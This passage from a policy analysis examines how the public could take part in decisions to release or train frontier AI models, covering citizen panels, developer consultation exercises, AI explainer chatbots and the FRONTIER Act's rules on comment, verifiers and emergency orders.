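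The jurors could distinguish between uses of a technology that few of them could have built. But a jury of 18 is too small to measure public opinion. Even with randomly chosen jurors, a 12 to 6 split would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Officials would learn more from the jurors' reasons than from the split. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that deliberation can help people understand an issue even if they don't end up agreeing.

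A panel on a frontier model would need someone to write the briefing. In South Korea, both sides had experts who could examine the case for the reactors. For an unreleased model, the developer would have most of the evidence, and its critics might have nothing to put in their half of the briefing paper. An outside evaluator such as METR could supply some of the missing evidence if it had enough access, or the authority could pay for an adviser.

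A small panel could promise confidentiality, as trial jurors sometimes must, and then see results that an authority couldn't publish. Its members might understand the decision much better than people who send written comments. Everyone else would have to trust them, which is easier to justify if a lottery picked them than if the developer did.

### What AI developers have asked the public

AI developers have run or supported exercises of this kind for several years:

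| Exercise | Who took part | What the organisers asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and the Royal Society of Arts, 2019 | A citizens' jury of 25 to 29 people | Benefits and risks of decisions made by algorithms |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2022 | Several thousand people from more than 30 countries | Policies against bullying and harassment on Meta's services |
| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which risks of AI concerned them most |
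| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for how a chatbot should behave |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for AI chatbots, such as how humanlike they should be |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | Which answers a model should give to sensitive requests |
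| Stanford University with Meta and other companies, 2025 | People in the US and India | What AI agents should be allowed to do |

None of them asked participants whether a company should train or release a particular model. The 2023 exercise on risks came closest, since its results could inform which dangers a developer tests for. But ranking worries is quite different from judging whether a test result is good enough.

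Anthropic's exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, had an unusually direct effect on a model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Participants proposed more than 1,100 statements and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a second constitution, which overlapped with its own by about half. It then trained a small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than the other model and did about as well in language and mathematics.

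This shows that a developer can turn lay people's preferences into training instructions and measure the result. But the participants didn't question experts or study evidence, so the exercise was more like a survey than a Danish panel. Anthropic also decided what to do with the result. When it announced its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

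OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of involving the public in setting rules for AI. For its 2025 project, it compared participants' preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed the document in some places and kept its own position in others, so participants' views could affect a document the company uses. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), an adviser to Meta's 2022 forum suggested that its participants could have had more power over decisions.

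The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed nine people working in commercial AI labs and three experts on public participation. The labs rarely used participatory methods and had no common standards for them. When they did consult people, they often did so late in a product's development, and sometimes consulted only specialists such as lawyers and doctors. One interviewee said that outside experts signed non-disclosure agreements and that their work became the company's property. Such an expert might learn exactly what a public comment needed to include but be unable to disclose it.

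Some of the obstacles were commercial. Participation takes time and money, and one interviewee said of product teams that "their goal is to ship product". The interviews ended in early 2023, before most of the exercises in the table, so companies may do more now than the interviews suggest, but they are still under pressure to release quickly.

Interviewees also doubted that participation suits general-purpose models, because it works best with a clear use to discuss. One pointed out that a general-purpose technology, unlike a medical device, has no specific intended use. This is a difficulty during early research, but an approval decision would reduce it because the company would be asking to give a specific version to specific customers with specific safeguards. A panel could discuss whether vetted hospitals should get the model before everyone else, even if nobody could list everything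 the hospitals might do with it.

### Chatbots that explain the record

Lay people who do get the evidence may still find it unreadable. Georgetown Law (2025) blames opaque procedures and technocratic language for much of the difficulty that ordinary people have in dealing with agencies. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes to use AI for three tasks when an agency makes a rule:

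- A chatbot would explain the proposal in plain words, answer questions about how it affects the reader, and cite the documents behind each answer.
- An interactive form would help people work out what they object to, what evidence they have and which part of the record it concerns. They could still write freely if they preferred.
- Software would group comments by the issues they raise, so that the agency could answer each issue once and show how it had done so.

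The second task could be the most valuable. If a hill farmer writes that he can't keep his lambs any longer, an official may read it as a complaint about money. A good AI assistant would ask why, learn that he has no pasture left, and point to the page where the agency assumed that farmers could wait three weeks. *Knowledge in the People*, by Farina and her colleagues, opens with a mediator who wonders why he wants to break people's accounts into lists of issues when they want to tell him another story. An AI assistant could do the same and drop the detail that matters because it didn't fit any category on the form.

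Whoever controls the explanation can influence the comments. In the earlier example of a model that passed 100 safety tests, a chatbot could say that the model "passed every test" or that its failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Both statements are correct, but they would give readers very different impressions. Caputo recognises that an agency could use its chatbot to promote the outcome it wants. He would require the chatbot to present credible alternatives with their best arguments, have an independent body check samples of its answers, and let people challenge a decision in court if the explanations were biased.

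Those safeguards seem sensible, but in AI approvals the chatbot's supplier may have a conflict of interest. Caputo suggests that agencies could build their chatbots with frontier AI companies. The hospital group might then have to ask a model from OpenAI or one of its competitors whether an OpenAI model is safe. An authority could reduce the conflict by letting people choose between assistants from different suppliers, or by publishing the record in a form that any software can read. People could then compare the explanations, although those with money could buy better help.

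Caputo's article proposes such tools but doesn't test whether they would produce better comments. He warns against letting AI settle questions of value, because that could make a political choice look neutral. In the example with 10 lives saved and a possible 200 lost, software could usefully show how the answer changes with p, but it shouldn't decide how much the patients' deaths count.

If the authority withheld evidence, an assistant could not supply it. For example, if the record omits how many times testers tried to get around a model's safeguards, an honest assistant can only tell the reader that the number is missing.

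## What would the proposed laws give the public, and could comment keep pace with releases?

The most detailed bill in Congress on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the bill, a developer still wouldn't need permission to release a model. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make general rules, licensed private firms would assess the biggest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model in an emergency. The public would have a right to comment only on the general rules.

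### Comments on the rules

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies section 553 of the APA to every regulation made under it, so the Under Secretary would have to take public comments on each one. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days, covering the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of the private verifiers, and how large a change to a model or framework must be before the developer has to report it.

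These rules would decide much of what the hospital group from the earlier examples cares about. The licensing rules, for instance, must include minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments, so the group could ask that every assessment of cyber risk cover attacks through outside maintenance firms. The group would have to act quickly, because officials would have only six months to draft three sets of rules, take comments, answer them and publish the results.

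Other important choices would be licensing decisions, and the APA doesn't require comment on those. A firm that wants to become a verifier must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the plan. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on licences, and the group could at least use the rulemaking to ask that these panels include hospital security staff.

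The Under Secretary could also raise the threshold of 10^26 training operations by regulation, but not lower it. As algorithms improve, anyone who thinks a model trained with half that much computing is dangerous would have to persuade Congress instead.

### What people could read

Like California's SB 53, the bill lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. It is stricter in requiring every frontier developer, not only the large ones, to report on its risk assessments and their results, and to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But developers could also redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public report, which might cover much of what the hospital group wants to know about safeguards. If a company gave a model to selected customers under confidentiality terms for security reasons, it could postpone the public report until a more open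 release.

Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are good enough. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report.

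The verifiers' reports could be very useful, but the bill requires only the regular ones to be published. If a verifier learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. People could therefore read in March that a company's safeguards were adequate, and not find out until October that the verifier had changed its mind in April. A freedom-of-information request wouldn't help because the bill exempts these documents. Congress could fix this by requiring redacted versions of the supplemental reports to be published too.

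A member of the public who thinks a verifier's report is too heavily redacted has no right to challenge the redactions. The US Attorney General can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and so can a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports. The hospital group could try to persuade its state's attorney general to request a review.

Outsiders have no guaranteed part in the assessments either. A verifier may hire specialist subcontractors, and the Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time. The group could write to the verifier and the Under Secretary, but neither would have to reply. The developer picks and pays the verifier. However, the verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death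 or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

Anyone could report a "critical safety incident" confidentially. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The definition of such an incident is also narrow, so an attack that closed one hospital for a week would probably not qualify unless the developer had lost control of the model or the harm was catastrophic.

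The sponsors' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation and required CAISI to meet twice a year with agencies, companies and other stakeholders chosen by its director. The July bill contains neither provision. Losing the whistleblower protection probably matters more, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows what a company has redacted.

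### Who weighs the benefits against the risk

A verifier, which is a private firm, must first judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. The Under Secretary influences this judgment by approving the firm's methods, and the developer then decides whether to release the model.

This comparison counts all anticipated benefits, including small ones, but counts harm only if a single incident could exceed the thresholds in SB 53, which are 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as helping with a weapon or attacking a network without human oversight. If a model made 2,000 thefts of $1 million each possible, the $2 billion in losses would not count because no single theft is large enough.

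The standard also has no upper limit on risk. Take a medical model that would save 10,000 lives a year, with a one-in-four chance each year of an incident that kills 30,000 people. The expected loss is

0.25 × 30,000 = 7,500 lives,

so the model would pass if the verifier simply compared expected lives. Plenty of people would refuse that gamble, especially if they were unlikely to need the medicine. They could ask for a maximum risk that no benefit can justify, but the Under Secretary might lack the power to set one once Congress had fixed the standard.

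Public comment on the method of weighing would be more promising. The minimum requirements for assessments could specify how verifiers must estimate benefits and whether they must report who receives them. Without such rules, each verifier could use a different method, and developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient one.

### An emergency order, day by day

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This test doesn't include the model's benefits. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need their agreement.

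If the Secretary decided on March 1 that a model was about to help criminals attack hospitals, and served a provisional order on the developer that day, the developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. The developer would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent. It could see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it.

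The provisional order would lapse by April 15 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings.

Neither the hospitals that fear the model nor the customers who depend on it would have a right to speak at the hearing. They might not know about the hearing, because the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. The public might therefore wait 45 days for the government's reasons, longer than the 18 days that the controls on Fable 5 lasted. If Lutnick had used a provisional order and then lifted it, he would have had to publish his reasons for lifting it but not the order itself. Four congressional committees would have received a copy of the order within three days.

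A final order would have to include the facts and main reasons behind it. It would also have to include a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary had already published methods for making one. That condition would give the Secretary an unfortunate incentive not to publish any methods.

Court review would again favour those who want a model released. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and a customer with standing might be able to as well. Someone who thinks the Secretary should have issued an order would find it much harder to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

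One clause could still help the public indirectly, by barring any federal official, including the president, from limiting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That might prevent some private requests like the one to OpenAI in June. But officials could give another reason, such as espionage, and the bill gives only the developer a right to sue. A company that had chosen to cooperate would be unlikely to sue.

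### The November revision and other proposals

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19. In her release, which Targeted News Service carried, she said the full text would follow, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast reported that the text wasn't out yet. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so she will have to introduce the bill again.

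The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The main known change in the revision is that it would not override stricter state laws. A state could then try to make developers publish their safety reports 30 days before release, so that people could comment on them in time.

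Technology companies want a single national rule. Their trade group CCIA opposed a broad Connecticut AI law partly because it risked a "fragmented regulatory environment". That complaint is fair for reports, since states could require different contents and formats, but less so for waiting periods, which can run at the same time. If one state required 14 days and another 30, a developer would wait 30 days in total.

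According to the same Politico report, the revision would also require more reporting of safety incidents and add audits and disclosures on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI with people doing little of the work. The revision's text would determine whether the public sees those disclosures.

Other proposals would change who examines a model. Anthropic wants a transparent process for blocking unsafe releases, but this could still leave the public out. The developer might get written reasons and a hearing while everyone else learns very little. Third Way, a centrist think tank, has called for mandatory vetting. If that meant a licence for each model, the public would have a right to comment only if Congress added one.

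Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. If it were private, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Freedom of Information Act would not normally apply to it, so Congress would have to grant public rights separately. One precedent is FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. It files its proposed rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them for comment. A similar process for AI would let people comment on the tests, but probably not on the results for a particular model.

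### Seven weeks in the lead

All these schemes face the objection that AI moves too fast for public comment. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the lead on its index of model capabilities changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026. The median leader kept the lead for about 49 days. A 30-day comment period would take up about 61% of that time.

A developer would keep its whole lead, rather than lose 61% of it, if its rivals had to wait 30 days too. If company A has a model ready on day 0 and company B has a better one ready on day 49, A leads for 49 days. If both must wait 30 days, they release on days 30 and 79, and A still leads for 49 days. If only A has to wait, its lead falls to 19 days. The developer's complaint is therefore much stronger when a law doesn't cover some of its rivals, such as foreign companies whose models Americans can download.

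Customers would still get every model a month later, and this could cost lives. In the earlier example, a model would save 10 lives a year but might enable an attack that kills 200 people. Waiting 30 days would cost

10 × 30/365 ≈ 0.8 lives.

If the model stays in use for a year and the comments reduce the chance of the attack by d, they save 200 × d lives on average. The wait is worthwhile if

200 × d > 0.8, or d > 0.4%.

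A good comment about remotely maintained scanners could plausibly achieve this, though a thousand form letters probably couldn't. The comment period also needn't add a full 30 days. If the government spends that month testing the model, as the June executive order allows, people could comment at the same time.

The number of models may be a bigger problem than the length of each review. If six developers each submitted a new model every two months, the authority would conduct 36 reviews a year. At 30 days each, about three would be open at any time. That would be too many for a hospital group with one security specialist to follow, though a large company could manage it.

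### Thirty days under three designs

Suppose that on day 0 a developer asks for permission to release the model that worries the hospital group, and the authority must decide by day 30. Congress could let the public take part in at least three ways.

The authority could invite comments on each model by publishing a notice and a redacted file on day 1, closing the comments on day 21 and using the remaining nine days to answer them. The group would have time to explain how its members' scanners work, but not to commission new tests. The authority might struggle more than the commenters. If it received 500 technical objections, some machine-written, and each took four hours to check, the work would take 2,000 hours. One person can work about 56 hours in the seven working days available, so the authority would need 36 specialists for this model alone. Without them, it would probably give standard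 replies or miss its deadline.

Alternatively, the authority could take comments on its general standards once a year and publish its decision on each model, with reasons. The group could spend 60 days arguing for a hospital-network test without delaying any release. On day 30 it would learn how the model had done on the test and why officials had approved it. If the law let the group sue, a court could also compare the decision with the published standard.

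The weakness of this design is that standards become outdated. At a rate of one new leading model every seven weeks, about seven would appear before the next yearly revision. If one had a dangerous ability that the standard didn't cover, the authority would need the power to add a temporary test immediately and take comments afterwards. Developers would also have the most staff to send to meetings about the standards, as factories did with the EPA's air pollution rules.

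The last option is a standing panel with confidential access. It might have 15 members, including security specialists, doctors and some people chosen by lottery. They would see the full file on day 0 under terms like those of a protective order in a nuclear case. They could ask for extra tests until day 10 and would publish their findings, including any dissent, on day 25. The authority would have to answer the findings in its decision. The hospital group could send the panel questions at any time, so the group wouldn't have to watch for each new model.

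A panel like this could check things that written commenters can't, such as how hard the testers tried to get around the safeguards. It would also create new risks. If each of the 15 members had an independent 1% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14% (1 − 0.99^15). Members would also deal with the same few companies repeatedly, and some might hope to work for them. Fixed terms and a ban on industry jobs for a few years afterwards would help, though the ban would deter some good candidates.

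The panel wouldn't be expensive. If five members were each paid $1,000 a day and spent ten days on each model, a review would cost $50,000, and 36 reviews a year would cost $1.8 million before support staff. That is nearly a fifth of the $10 million CAISI gets each year, but very little for companies that spend billions on AI.

| Test | Comments on each model | Comments on standards, with published decisions | Standing panel |
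|---|---|---|---|
| Do people hear while the decision is open? | Yes | For the standard, but not for the model unless the authority also announces each review | The panel does; others only if the authority announces the review |
| Can they test the reasons? | Only with the redacted file | They can test the standard beforehand, and the decision after it is made | The panel can, with the full file |
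| Do they have time and skill? | Three weeks, with no help | Two months a year, enough to find an expert | Yes, if the members are well chosen and have staff |
| Can someone enforce a reasoned answer? | If the law requires answers and lets commenters sue | Yes for the standard; for each model, only if the law adds a right to sue | If the law requires an answer and lets the panel or others go to court |
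| Secrecy | A detailed notice may help attackers and rivals | The authority can keep test questions secret | The panel sees secrets, so a leak could do more damage |
| Capture by industry | Developers talk to officials throughout | Developers can dominate the work on standards | Members may grow close to a few companies |
| Cost | High for the authority and for commenters | Moderate, and mostly once a year | Low for the public; moderate for the authority |

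For ordinary releases, combining public comments on standards with a standing panel would work better than either alone. The public would help decide what to test, and the panel could check whether the authority had tested it properly. Comments on each model would be worthwhile in a few cases, above all when a developer wants to let people download the parameters, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

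The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this combination. It lets the public comment on general rules, and it provides for verifiers with deep access, whose six-monthly reports become public. But it doesn't tie those reports to releases. At the pace Epoch AI measured, three or four new leading models could appear between one report and the next.

### Thirty days before a training run

A delay before training can cost more than a delay before release if the computers are already waiting. The earlier example of a run at California's threshold used about 26,000 chips for twenty weeks. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, 30 idle days would cost

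26,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 ≈ $37 million.

But companies plan their large training runs well in advance. If they had to give notice when they reserved the chips, the review could finish before the chips were available and would not delay training.

Secrecy would make public comments on each planned training run much less useful. A useful notice would describe the planned computing, the training methods and the expected capabilities, and rivals would learn a lot from it. If the authority removed those details, most commenters could say little beyond whether they wanted the company to build more capable models. That is a serious question, but it would hardly change from one run to the next, so it makes more sense to invite comment on it when writing a general rule.

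For training, public comment on general standards would work better than comment on each run. People could comment on how quickly staff must respond to an alert, which outside systems a model may reach during training, and who has the power to stop the run. The authority could then publish a short decision on each run, and might withhold the company's plans until the model's release.

A panel would have less to examine at the start of a training run than before a release, but it could review the model again during the run. In a twenty-week run, it might examine saved copies of the model every five weeks and recommend a pause if a new ability appeared. This would be more useful than one long review at the start, although the panel would need staff who could interpret results within days.

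The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the public very little before training. Large developers would have to register before developing a frontier model, but the published list would name the companies but not their training runs. Every three months, they would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. The Secretary could suspend a training run by emergency order, but the public might not know the run existed until then.
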